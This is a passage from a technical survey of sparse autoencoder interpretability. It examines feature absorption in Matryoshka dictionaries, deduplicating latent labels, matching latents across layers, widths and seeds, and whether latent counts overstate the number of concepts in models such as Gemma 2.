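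The last term, with weight $\alpha$, helps prevent dead latents. For Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents take part in all five reconstructions, so they have to cover common, general features. The last 34,816 take part only in the fifth and can be more specialised.

The dog and labrador vectors from the earlier example show why this discourages absorption. Suppose the dog latent is among the first 2,048 and the labrador latent is among the last 34,816. On a labrador token, the stream contains $v_d + v_l$. If the dog latent fires, the first four reconstructions each miss only $v_l$, for a squared error of 1. If the labrador latent has absorbed the dog direction and the dog latent doesn't fire, each of the four misses both vectors, for a squared error of 2. Absorption saves one active latent in the full dictionary, but it now adds 4 to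 the total squared error on every labrador token.

Bussmann and colleagues trained these dictionaries on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens. Both had 65,536 latents. They used the first-letter tests of Chanin and colleagues to measure absorption and splitting. With 40 latents active on average, the results were:

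| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average number of latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Explained variance was two percentage points lower, and training took about 50% longer. Both types damaged the language model's predictions by a similar amount when more latents were active. When Bussmann and colleagues gave more weight to the largest reconstruction, predictions improved but absorption got worse, so the advantage seems to come from the pressure on the smaller sets.

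Matryoshka latents also share fewer parts. In a separate comparison of dictionaries with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka decoder columns, compared with 55% for BatchTopK. Matryoshka dictionaries improved or stayed stable on almost all of the tests as width increased from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, whereas other types often got worse.

Nesting also removes the need to match latents between widths when building an inventory. Five separate dictionaries with the sizes used for Gemma 2 2B would contain 118,784 latents. The Matryoshka dictionary contains 65,536, and each latent in a smaller set is the same unit in the larger ones. Earlier latents in the dictionary also tend to be more general. The dictionary still has separate entries for "dog" and "labrador", but a search for the general concept should find a latent that covers most of its cases.

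The loss protects a general latent only when it belongs to a smaller set than the specific one. If both are among the last 34,816 latents, they contribute only to the same reconstruction, and absorption is as advantageous as before. First letters are very common concepts, so their latents probably belong to the smaller sets. The absorption rate of 0.05 may therefore understate absorption for rarer categories, such as a family of chemical compounds.

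Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant and vary between training runs. They looked for a stable core of latents in a 65k dictionary at the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. In each of seven training cycles, they ranked the core and the first group of other latents by estimated influence on the next-token prediction, and kept the smallest set that accounted for 90% of their total estimated influence. The final core consisted of the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles.

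Martin-Linares and Ling considered only the core and the most general group, and they favoured latents with a strong influence on predictions, so rare concepts had little chance of being selected. The figure of 197 is therefore not an estimate of how many concepts the model represents. They also copied the encoder weights of the selected latents into the next cycle and froze them, which helped many of the 197 persist. Independent training runs might agree on a different set.

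Gemma Scope 2 uses a version of this loss, so its general latents should have fewer gaps than those of the first Gemma Scope. But the measurements above come from dictionaries that Bussmann and colleagues trained for an older model. The 16k and 262k dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2 are separate releases, so a concept can still have an entry in each.

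## What near-identical labels show

The easiest way to look for repeats in a suite is to compare its labels, which requires no weights and no run of the language model. However, a count of distinct labels may be too low because explainers gave different latents the same coarse label. It may also be too high if they labelled latents for one concept differently after working from different examples of its use.

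### One label for different latents

Even experts reuse labels heavily. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. These latents have only 235 distinct labels, and 101 latents share the label "plural nouns". Of the 235 labels, 129 belong to a single latent, so the other 593 latents (82%) share a label with at least one other. But many of the Gemma latents come from one conceptual area, so labels in a whole suite may repeat less often.

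Of the 106 reused labels, 60 appear at two or more layers. The paper argues that latents at different layers cannot be the same feature, because each SAE latent belongs to one layer. Such latents are separate units, but they can still represent the same concept. The "plural nouns" latents may therefore include real duplicates as well as latents that respond to plural nouns in different contexts.

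Automatic labels can be just as coarse. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, labelled latents with Llama 3.1 70B and released many of the labels through Neuronpedia. Two latents at layer 0 have labels beginning "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" and "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts". Both labels would fit a large share of English nouns, so their similarity is weak evidence that the latents are alike.

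Paulo and colleagues score labels with two tests. In detection, a judge model uses the label to predict which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are highlighted, and the judge predicts whether those tokens activate the latent. The two noun labels scored 0.57 and 0.56 on fuzzing, close to the roughly 0.5 expected from guessing, so the test does identify them as poor.

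A label can be too coarse and still score well. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of the text, so random passages where a latent does not fire usually have nothing to do with its subject. Suppose a latent fires only on "evidence" in court reports. The label "legal language" would separate those passages from random ones nearly as well as a precise label would. Paulo and colleagues suggest a harder test that uses passages from latents with similar decoder columns. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not be used to distinguish very similar latents.

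### Different labels for one concept

Paulo and colleagues also show how much a label depends on the examples the explainer sees. They labelled the same latents twice, once from the passages with the strongest activations and once from randomly chosen passages on which the latent fired. Two latents from the 131k residual-stream dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B gave these results, with the labels shortened:

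| Latent | Examples shown | Label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, 209 | strongest | a buffer that separates or protects things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Layer 8, 209 | random | separation, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Layer 32, 293 | strongest | food, often leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Layer 32, 293 | random | words near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

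Random examples gave the better label for latent 209 and the worse one for latent 293, so neither way of choosing examples is always right. The passages for latent 209 also include "buffet", "rebuffs" and the footballer Buffon, which suggests that the latent responds mainly to the letters "buff". A single latent can get labels as different as "food" and "words near prepositions", so two duplicates can also get very different labels, as in the "panic" chain in GPT-2 small.

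The latent for "same" at layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B fires on far more examples than an explainer can use. Neuronpedia lists it as firing on 0.168% of tokens and says the sample behind its page contains 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. If the percentage comes from that sample, the latent fired about 5,300 times. An explainer that happened to be given several passages containing "same" twice could easily produce a label about repetition, like the one this latent has.

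### Comparing labels as vectors

Researchers compare labels that differ in wording by turning each one into a vector with an embedding model, which is trained to produce vectors that point in similar directions for texts with similar meanings. They measure the similarity of two labels as the cosine similarity of their vectors.

These similarities can replace decoder cosines in the matching methods described earlier, either by pairing each latent with the one whose label is closest or by finding the best one-to-one assignment. Another option is to cluster the labels by linking every pair with similarity above a cut-off and treating each connected group as one concept.

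The number of groups depends on the cut-off. Take ten real labels quoted earlier:

- three about the word "same", from Gemma 2 9B
- three from the GPT-2 chain: 'instances of the word "panic"', "Terms related to panic and anxiety" and "Words related to a sense of urgency or crisis"
- three about punctuation at the ends of sentences, from Gemma
- one about particle physics

For illustration, suppose the "same" labels all have similarities above 0.85 with one another, and so do the punctuation labels. The "panic and anxiety" label has a similarity of 0.78 with the label for the word "panic" and 0.70 with the one about crisis. Those last two have a similarity of only 0.55, and all other pairs are below 0.5. Two cut-offs then give these counts:

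| Labels | Groups at 0.85 | Groups at 0.65 | Concepts, judging by when the latents fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| "same" | 1 | 1 | 1, if the latents are duplicates |
| "panic" | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| punctuation | 1 | 1 | 3, if the differences in firing reflect separate concepts |
| particle physics | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The stricter cut-off gives the right total only because two errors cancel out. It counts the panic concept three times, and it merges three punctuation latents that follow different aspects of a story. The looser cut-off correctly merges the panic labels but still merges the punctuation labels, and no cut-off below 1 could reliably separate nearly identical labels.

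The rule for forming groups matters too. At 0.65, the labels for "panic" and "crisis" share a group only because both are linked to "panic and anxiety". If every pair in a group had to pass the cut-off, they would be in separate groups and there would be five groups in total. In a list of millions of labels, a chain of such links could join unrelated subjects.

Shared phrasing also raises the similarity between labels. Many labels begin with "terms related to" or "instances of the word", so their embeddings may be closer than their subjects are.

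### Labels at nearby layers

Paulo and colleagues used labels to measure how similar the dictionaries at different layers are in meaning. They used the 16k Gemma Scope dictionaries for the residual stream and MLP outputs of Gemma 2 9B. For each pair of layers, they matched latents one-to-one by their decoder columns with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard solver for the assignment problem also used in SAE Match. They then compared the embeddings of the matched latents' labels.

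They used the Frobenius inner product to measure how well the decoders themselves aligned. It multiplies the corresponding entries of two matrices and adds up the results. After matching, it equals the sum of the dot products between matched decoder vectors, which is the quantity decoder matching maximises. The labels are a useful independent check on these matches because the explainer has no access to the decoder weights.

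In the residual stream, dictionaries at nearby layers were highly similar, while the MLP dictionaries were harder to align. One would expect this if the residual stream carries concepts forward and each MLP block writes something new. But Paulo and colleagues present the results as heatmaps and do not report the average similarity of matched labels or the share of pairs with equivalent labels. The study therefore supports the view that latents repeat between nearby layers, but it does not show how many do.

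They also describe no control in which the second dictionary's labels are randomly reassigned among the matched latents. This would show how much of the similarity comes from the explainer's style alone. The MLP dictionaries partly serve as a control, because shared style should raise the similarity of their labels too.

The comparison between the two sites has other weaknesses. Labels for residual-stream latents scored slightly higher than those for MLP latents, so some of the difference may come from label quality. Sparsity also varies more from layer to layer in the MLP dictionaries. Their average L0 is 34, 73, 32 and 72 at layers 22 to 25, while that of the residual-stream dictionaries stays between 32 and 39 from layer 11 to layer 40. Balagansky and colleagues blamed uneven sparsity for poor matches in Gemma 2 2B, and it may have made the MLP dictionaries look less similar here.

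Label quality also varies with depth, with scores lowest in the first few layers and roughly constant after that. Low label similarity in early layers may therefore reflect poor labels as much as a real lack of shared concepts.

### How closely labels follow decoder directions

Zhang and Wang embedded the labels with sentence-BERT, a model for comparing sentences, and compared label similarity with the cosine similarity of decoder weights for 95,206 pairs of latents. On average, label similarity rose steadily with decoder cosine. The Spearman rank correlation across the pairs was 0.42.

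Zhang and Wang report a p-value below $10^{-10}$, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But with this many pairs, a correlation of just over 0.02 would produce such a p-value if the pairs were independent. The size of the correlation matters more here, and at 0.42, one ranking accounts for only about 18% of the variance in the other.

A Spearman correlation of 0.42 between decoder similarity and label similarity leaves many exceptions. If the two similarities, suitably rescaled, follow a joint normal distribution, roughly 29% of the pairs in the top tenth by decoder similarity would also be in the top tenth by label similarity, compared with 10% if there were no relation.

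This correlation is high enough for comparing large groups, such as the dictionaries at neighbouring and distant layers, because errors on individual pairs partly average out. It is too low to justify merging two latents just because their labels match.

Some of the exceptions are not labelling errors. A label usually describes when a latent fires, while the decoder column is what the latent writes. Shards such as the latents for "the" and "whose" should therefore have different labels, even though their decoder columns are similar.

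*SAEExplainer* (2026) defines a measure of the opposite mismatch, where labels are similar but decoder columns are not. It takes the 10% of pairs with the lowest decoder cosine and calculates what percentage of them are also in the top 10% of all pairs for label similarity. If label similarity and decoder cosine were unrelated, the result would be 10%. Under the normal distribution above, it would be about 1.3%.

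A 16k dictionary has about 134 million pairs of latents, so the most distant tenth contains 13.4 million, and 1.3% of those is still about 170,000. Most would not have near-identical labels, because the top tenth for label similarity is so loose a standard that the average latent has about 1,600 partners. Some pairs that meet a stricter standard may also belong together, such as latents with opposite decoder columns that represent the high and low values of one variable.

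### Labels that miss what a latent represents

Some labels are wrong or incomplete, and standard scores indicate roughly how often. Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.70 for the 16k dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B and 0.74 for the 131k ones, against 0.51 for random labels. With a typical 16k label, the judge model therefore misclassified about three passages in ten. Some of that error may come from the judge, since scores were lower when a smaller model did the judging.

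Labels based on input text are especially likely to fail for latents that mainly influence the output. Latent 157 in the 131k dictionary at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the text on which it fires, and its detection score was 0.6. Two latents with this effect could get completely different labels from their input text, even though labels based on their output might match.

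Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether labels can identify the latents relevant to a task, using a 131k Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. For each of three tasks, they took the eight latents whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet label them, and had OpenAI's o1 rank them by relevance. In a task about whether a sentence contained "living room", o1 ranked a latent labelled as mentions of living rooms first and one labelled as objects and materials related to scientific experiments last.

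They then tested classifiers on changed inputs, such as sentences in another language. On two tasks, the top-ranked latent alone worked better than all eight, although the gains in AUC were small (0.024 and 0.052). AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one. For the third task, whether a historical figure was a politician, they concluded that all eight latents were needed. Latents whose labels seemed less relevant still carried useful information for this task, and clustering by label would probably not have grouped them together.

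Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for latents that predicted a dataset's answer in a way their label did not explain. For example, a latent might separate text about Italy from other text but have a label about the names of researchers. The effect of such an error on a count depends on the rest of the list:

| Other labels in the list | Effect of the wrong label on the count |
|---|---|
| a different latent correctly labelled as researchers' names | one too few, because two concepts share a label |
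| a duplicate latent correctly labelled as Italy | one too many, because one concept has two labels |
| neither | the total is right, but Italy is missing and the list has a false entry for researchers' names |

A latent that responds to two unrelated things can also lower the count. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that fires on both Socrates and Los Angeles but whose label mentions only Socrates. If no other latent represents Los Angeles, it will be missing from the list.

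The number of distinct labels can therefore be higher or lower than the number of concepts. The 235 labels for the 722 hand-labelled latents could be too few, because "plural nouns" is coarse, or too many, because some labels may be different names for the same concept.

### Removing repeats from a whole suite

There seems to be no published work from 2025 or 2026 that removes duplicate labels from an entire suite. Checking which labels are true duplicates is much harder than embedding the labels and searching for close matches. If the roughly 33 million latents in Gemma Scope's headline count had labels of 15 tokens each, embedding them would cost about $65 at the $0.13 per million tokens that Paulo and colleagues quote. There are about 550 trillion pairs to compare, but approximate search methods can find close neighbours without comparing them all.

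*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2025) merges latents on a smaller scale, grouping the latents of an SAE into broader topics without using labels. The method estimates how strongly each latent is associated with each word and keeps the smallest set of words that makes up 90% of the latent's total association. It then averages the embeddings of those words, weighted by strength of association, and clusters the resulting vectors. This avoids differences in how an explainer phrases its labels. However, latents for Paris and London might be grouped together because their words have similar meanings, and latents that fire on the same word in different contexts would look alike.

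Cao and colleagues use a language model to simplify circuits, the sets of connected latents behind a particular behaviour. The model writes a one-sentence caption for each latent from its strongest examples and sorts the latents into clusters. The instructions fix the number of clusters in advance and require every latent to go into exactly one. These constraints are reasonable for making a circuit easier to read, but a preset number of clusters cannot show how many concepts there are.

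For a whole suite, label similarity would work best as a first search for possible duplicates. Researchers could then compare when the candidates fire and what effects they have to decide which to merge, and check a sample of latents with dissimilar labels to estimate how many duplicates the search missed.

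## Whether latent counts overstate the number of concepts

Once researchers have matched latents across layers, they can count chains instead of latents. In the simplest case, a model has $L$ layers with one dictionary of $N$ latents each, and the matching between neighbouring layers is one-to-one. Every chain starts at a latent without a predecessor. All $N$ latents at the first layer start a chain. If a share $q$ of the latents at each later layer has no predecessor, each of those layers starts another $qN$, so the number of chains is

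$$N + (L-1)\,qN$$

The 16k residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B have 26 layers of 16,384 latents, or 425,984 in total. The values of $q$ below are illustrations, not measurements:

| $q$ | Chains | Chains as a share of latents | Average latents per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 98,304 | 23% | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 221,184 | 52% | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 344,064 | 81% | 1.2 |

No value of $q$ seems to have been published for these dictionaries. SAE Match gives every latent a partner, so without a cut-off it would make $q$ zero and leave only 16,384 chains. The strict threshold that Balcells and colleagues used on GPT-2 small would put $q$ between about 0.5 and 0.8.

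Small matching errors also have a large effect, because each missed match cuts a chain in two. If the true value of $q$ is 0.2 and the method misses a tenth of the real matches, the measured value is 0.28. The count then rises by a third, from 98,304 to 131,072.

The formula also works for many-to-one matching, but it then counts trees instead of chains. If a latent for financial crises has three narrower successors at the next layer, one-to-one matching counts at least three chains, while backward many-to-one matching counts one tree. The counts differ only because one-to-one matching gives each fragment its own entry.

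### Chains that join unlike latents

Similarity is not transitive, so latent A can match B and B can match C even when A and C have little in common. Two decoder columns with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart, so a chain of two such matches can link perpendicular directions. At a cosine of 0.95 the angle is about 18 degrees, and it takes five matches to link perpendicular directions.

That is the worst case, in which every step turns the same way. If each step instead turns in a new and unrelated direction, the cosines multiply, so a chain with a cosine of 0.95 at each step has a cosine of 0.77 between its ends after five steps and 0.28 after 25. The chain from official meetings to weddings in Gemma 2 2B shows that this kind of drift happens in practice.

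Researchers can prevent drift by requiring every latent in a chain to match the first one. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) do something similar by comparing each dictionary directly with every wider one. They used two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, which each turn a whole text into a single vector.

The number of matches they found also depends heavily on the threshold. Between the two models' 131,072-latent dictionaries, they found about 11,000 one-to-one matches with an activation correlation of at least 0.7, and about 27,000 at 0.5. Merging the matches would reduce the combined 262,144 latents to about 251,000 or 235,000, respectively. They also tried a stricter rule, which counts a match only if neither latent has another candidate above the threshold. Under that rule, lowering the threshold can reduce the number of matches, because more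 latents then have more than one candidate.

### Errors in both directions

Latent counts may be too high because some latents repeat a concept across layers and widths, some capture only a fragment of a concept, and some represent combinations of concepts. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) give a clear example in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, which studies how models choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They trained dictionaries on three models' embedding matrices, which hold each token's initial vector, and looked for latents that affect this choice.

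Pythia-70M, the smallest model, had eight identified latents for plural nouns. One responds mainly to people and organisations, another to concrete objects, and a third to religious and artistic subjects. Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B had only three identified plural latents each, although their dictionaries were wider. The higher count in Pythia-70M probably doesn't mean that it has more concepts of the plural.

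Counts can also be too low. A dictionary can lack latents for concepts the model has learned. For example, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has no latents for some London boroughs. A single latent can also cover several concepts. In a 4,096-latent dictionary for the Gemini model, Peng and colleagues found one that responds to the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. An inventory of that dictionary would have one entry for these, though they are at least four concepts and have separate latents in the 131,072-latent dictionary.

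Removing repeats therefore corrects only some of the errors. It could even make a total less accurate if the repeats had partly offset a larger number of missing concepts.

### What different training runs find

Paulo and Belrose's comparison of training runs provides evidence of both kinds of error. They trained nine dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one MLP block of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They matched latents one-to-one by encoder weights and again by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared only if both methods chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

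Two of the nine Pythia dictionaries shared 42% of their latents, compared with 30% for the 131,000-latent Llama 3 8B dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose compared each Pythia dictionary with the other eight and still found no counterpart for about 35% of its latents.

Taken at face value, the nine runs contain at least 124,000 different features, nearly four times as many as one dictionary can hold. About 103,000 of these appear in only one run each. The remaining latents represent at least another 21,000 features, because each feature can appear in at most nine runs.

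Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.87, above the average of 0.72, but its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another run was only 0.10. If the model represents this concept, the other run's dictionary seems to lack a latent for it, and a count based on that dictionary would be too low.

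Two training runs can divide the same content differently, for example if one has latents for colours and shapes and the other has latents for their combinations. Few latents would then match, and counting the latents from both runs would overstate the number of concepts. The share of matched latents therefore can't be used to tell whether each run missed concepts that the other found or the two runs divided the same content differently.

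Overlap between dictionaries also depends on how they are trained. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries overlapped less when they had more latents or more active latents, and more when training ran longer. ReLU dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries. These effects may help explain why Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of latents in their smaller GPT-2 dictionaries.

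Seeds affect chain counts as well. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and they think the good matches that Balagansky and colleagues found between layers probably depend on this. The shared seed may also explain why two latents for "same", at layers 8 and 9 of Gemma 2 9B, are both numbered 43. If so, the shared number is weak evidence that the two are linked, although latents with the same number usually differ a lot between layers.

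If the dictionary at each layer is trained with a different seed, $q$ could be high even if the model's concepts never changed. Suppose a 32-layer model kept the same concepts at every layer, and only 30% of latents recurred from one seed to the next. Then $q$ would be 0.7, and dictionaries of 131,072 latents each would produce nearly 3 million chains. Before interpreting $q$ as a property of the model, researchers would need to measure how often latents recur between seeds at a single layer.

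### Choosing the shortest description

Since sparsity can favour fragments, it is a poor guide to how many latents a concept should have. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that lets a sender transmit the model's activations in the fewest bits, with a fixed amount of error. For each token, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly. If the dictionary has $D$ latents and each strength takes $B$ bits, the length is at most roughly

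$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A wider dictionary may need fewer active latents, but identifying each one takes more bits. With a GPT-2 dictionary of 25,000 latents, 65 of them active and 7 bits for each strength, describing one token's activation takes 1,405 bits. Sending all 768 numbers in the activation vector at the same precision takes 5,376 bits.

At the opposite extreme, a dictionary could have one latent for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Only one would be active at a time, but the formula gives about 2,006 bits, nearly all of which are needed to identify the latent. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The ordinary dictionary has the shortest description with either figure.

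Their toy example applies the idea to fragments, using two concepts, A and B, that can occur separately or together. One dictionary has a latent for each concept, and the other has three latents, for A alone, B alone, and both together. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the shares of tokens with each concept, and $p_{AB}$ the share with both. The average number of active latents is $p_A + p_B$ in the first dictionary and $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$ in the second, so the three-latent dictionary is always sparser.

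To compare the description lengths, Ayonrinde and colleagues use the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is the average number of bits needed to report whether an event with probability $p$ has occurred. The first dictionary needs $H(p_A) + H(p_B)$ bits. The second needs $H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$. If each concept occurs on 10% of tokens, the results are:

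| Tokens with both | Active latents, two-latent dictionary | Active latents, three-latent dictionary | Bits, two-latent dictionary | Bits, three-latent dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, as expected by chance | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

The third latent starts to shorten the description when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, which is two and a half times as often as they would by chance. By this criterion, a combination should have its own latent only if it is common enough to shorten the description.

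However, the criterion removes fewer fragments than one might hope. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, 100 latents for combinations need about 0.62 bits per token, and 20 latents for separate colours and shapes need about 0.91. Colours and shapes always occur together in that example, so their combinations are far more common than they would be by chance.

Description length can also favour absorption. Encoding "dog" and "labrador" separately takes 0.367 bits per token, while the absorbed version takes 0.323. A code that encodes "labrador" only when "dog" is active takes 0.322 bits, so it keeps both concepts whole without using more bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest dictionaries with a tree structure that would allow such codes, but the ordinary SAEs in the suites don't have this structure.

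In a test of the criterion on images of handwritten digits, the dictionary with the shortest description, among those with equal reconstruction error, had latents for pen strokes that several digits could share. Wider, sparser dictionaries had latents that resembled whole digits, and narrower ones had latents for tiny pieces. The result depends on how much error the researcher allows, since a more exact reconstruction can justify more latents.

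The same reasoning could apply across layers. Once a receiver knows that a latent for "same" fired at layer 8, reporting that the concept is still present at layer 12 should take very few extra bits.

### Whether the model tells two latents apart

Description length depends on how latents fire and does not test whether the model processes them differently. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest a criterion based on the model's weights. Two decoder columns separated by a small angle may be redundant, or the MLP blocks may be able to distinguish them. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that researchers would still have to devise a mathematical procedure to determine which is true.

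A natural starting point is the difference between the two columns, $d_i - d_j$. An MLP block multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ before it applies its activation function. Leaving aside the scaling that models apply to the input, the block cannot distinguish two latents of equal strength if

$$W_1(d_i - d_j) = 0$$

This criterion will rarely be met exactly, because $W_1$ turns its input into a longer vector and usually sends no direction to zero. It therefore needs a threshold too, for how small a difference to ignore. Researchers would also have to check the attention heads and the later layers, which may respond to a difference that doesn't affect one MLP block.

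Solinsky and Pakhomov compared the effects of latents on one behaviour, although they did not carry out such a test. They paired sentences with singular and plural subjects, such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park". They swapped a latent's values between the two sentences, then measured later latents and the model's preference across 367 pairs of singular and plural verbs.

Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs split some features into multiple latents that should have counted as one. Two plural-noun latents from the first MLP block of Pythia-70M differed only trivially in their effects on later latents, and two plural-verb latents from the last attention block were consistently active together.

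Two latents can have similar effects on verbs without being duplicates. One latent strongly promotes plural verbs when researchers add it at the end of a phrase such as "The man that the dog sees". But in normal use, its activity depends on whether the nearer noun, "dog", is singular or plural, and the model does not use it to make the next verb agree with "man". A test of effects alone would group it with other plural-verb latents, even though it fires under different conditions.

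Latents can also look more different than they are. In a quick search based on gradients, which estimate the effect of a very small change, three plural-noun latents seemed important for two types of sentence, but only one seemed important for a third. When Solinsky and Pakhomov made full-sized changes, the other two also had strong effects on the third type. A functional test needs realistic interventions and several behaviours. For example, the plural latents for people and for objects might affect verbs in the same way but differ in their effects on "who" and "which".

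### Features that persist across dictionaries

Peng and colleagues begin by assuming that the model has a definite list of features, which they call atomic, and work out what SAEs should find if it does. They write the model's vector for an input $x$ as

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The matrix $A$ contains $M$ fixed directions, and $z(x)$ gives their strengths, at most $K$ of which are above zero. Small sets of directions are also assumed to be different enough that the strengths can be recovered from the vector.

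Under these assumptions, they prove that the list is unique in a fairly strong sense, provided that the strengths vary freely enough. Any other dictionary that reproduces the vectors exactly must sometimes use at least $K$ active features, and one with fewer than $M$ directions must sometimes use at least $2K$. $M$ would then be a natural count of the features in those vectors.

The theorem depends on the condition that strengths vary freely. In the example of coloured shapes, colour and shape always have equal strength, so one latent can represent "red square" perfectly. If some inputs were strongly red but only slightly square, and others the reverse, a single direction could not represent all the mixtures, and separate latents for colour and shape would have an advantage. Dorrell's argument that splitting has no natural stopping point assumes unlimited width, while this theorem applies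 to finite dictionaries and exact reconstruction, so the two results don't conflict. Real SAEs meet neither set of assumptions exactly.

If the theory is right, a small dictionary should find the most common features, and every larger one should keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this with widths from 512 to 131,072, calling a latent persistent if it had a match with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. They also trained second versions of three Gemini dictionaries from different seeds:

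| Width | Persistent latents | Share of the dictionary | Share matched in a second run at the same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 303 | 59.2% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 2,974 | 72.6% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 15,881 | 48.5% | 54.5% |

The number of persistent latents keeps rising with width, so these results provide a growing list of candidates but no estimate of $M$. The test is also easiest for the widest dictionary in the table, because only two larger ones exist. The share also depends on the sparsity setting. At a width of 4,096, it fell from 72.6% to 58.7% when Peng and colleagues used 128 active latents instead of 32.

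Some features also recur when the training text changes. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on different datasets and found matches for between 26% and 59% of latents. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, the match rate was mostly zero and never above 15%.

They also found cases where a general feature disappears as width increases and later returns. In the 512-latent Gemini dictionary, one latent for words starting with "a" fired on 88% to 100% of the words in each of four groups, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At a width of 2,048, the corresponding latent still fired on all the "ah" words but on only 24% to 39% of the words in each of the other groups. Those three groups now each had their own latent. At 131,072, a general latent again fired on at least 93% of the words in every group, and each group also had its own latent.

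The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents in the smaller dictionaries. This suggests that an overly strict limit on active latents causes some of the splitting, which better training could correct.

Counting only persistent latents as distinct concepts excludes those peculiar to one dictionary. But this favours common concepts, and columns matched at a cosine of 0.7 share only about half of their squared length. The mathematical guarantee is also weak. If feature frequencies follow a power law with exponent 1.5, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only with the cube root of the width. For 131,072 latents, that is about 51 times an unknown constant, although simulated dictionaries recovered many more. Peng and colleagues name testing the theory on residual streams as a next step.

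### Is there one correct count?

Leask and colleagues conclude from their stitching and meta-SAE results that SAEs do not find one basic set of features that every analysis should use ("canonical units"). On this view, SAEs of different widths divide the model's activity differently, and the resulting lists of features are equally legitimate.

In the reverse of the Einstein example, Peng and colleagues found a "transform" latent in a narrow dictionary that breaks down into latents from a wide one. They attribute combinations in large dictionaries, such as the related San Francisco latents in Claude 3 Sonnet, to a sparsity penalty that is too high. In their own Gemini dictionaries, the median cosine between latents for different prefixes starting with "a" fell from 0.144 at a width of 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072. However, the wider dictionary also had twice as many active latents, so width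 may not be the only cause. Leask and colleagues studied different models and kinds of vectors, so both sets of results may be right for the cases they cover.

The question also matters in the philosophy of language. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers a form of holism in which words get their meanings from their relations to other words. SAE features seem to support a rival view, in which the meaning of "king" consists of parts such as "masculine" and "royal". Grindrod argues that holism survives this challenge "provided that the features are countable".

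Duplicate latents make that condition hard to check. Counting features requires a rule for when two latents are the same feature, and each rule considered so far needs a threshold. The holist approach that Grindrod describes compares a word in two models by its nearest neighbours in each. Under this approach, two latents could be the same feature to a greater or lesser degree. A "dog" latent with neighbours for labradors and poodles would be only partly the same as a "dog" latent without them.

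A count can still be meaningful if researchers state how finely they divide concepts. For example, Peng and colleagues' test data include a classification of organisms with 4 kingdoms, 12 phyla, 33 classes, 131 orders and 276 families, counting only groups with at least 100 species. The number of kinds of organism in these data depends on the level, but each level has a definite count.

Latents have no such agreed levels, so the description of the method has to specify the dictionaries, the text, the measure of similarity, the threshold and the rule for forming groups instead. For example, another researcher could use the same dictionaries to reproduce a count of groups in which every latent has a correlation of at least 0.95 with the first. In the earlier version of their study, Paulo and Belrose take a similarly practical view, describing finding features as looking for useful categories,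 which researchers can divide further.

The right unit then depends on what the inventory is for:

| Purpose | A suitable entry |
|---|---|
| Searching for a subject | one group covering all layers and widths, with fragments listed under it |
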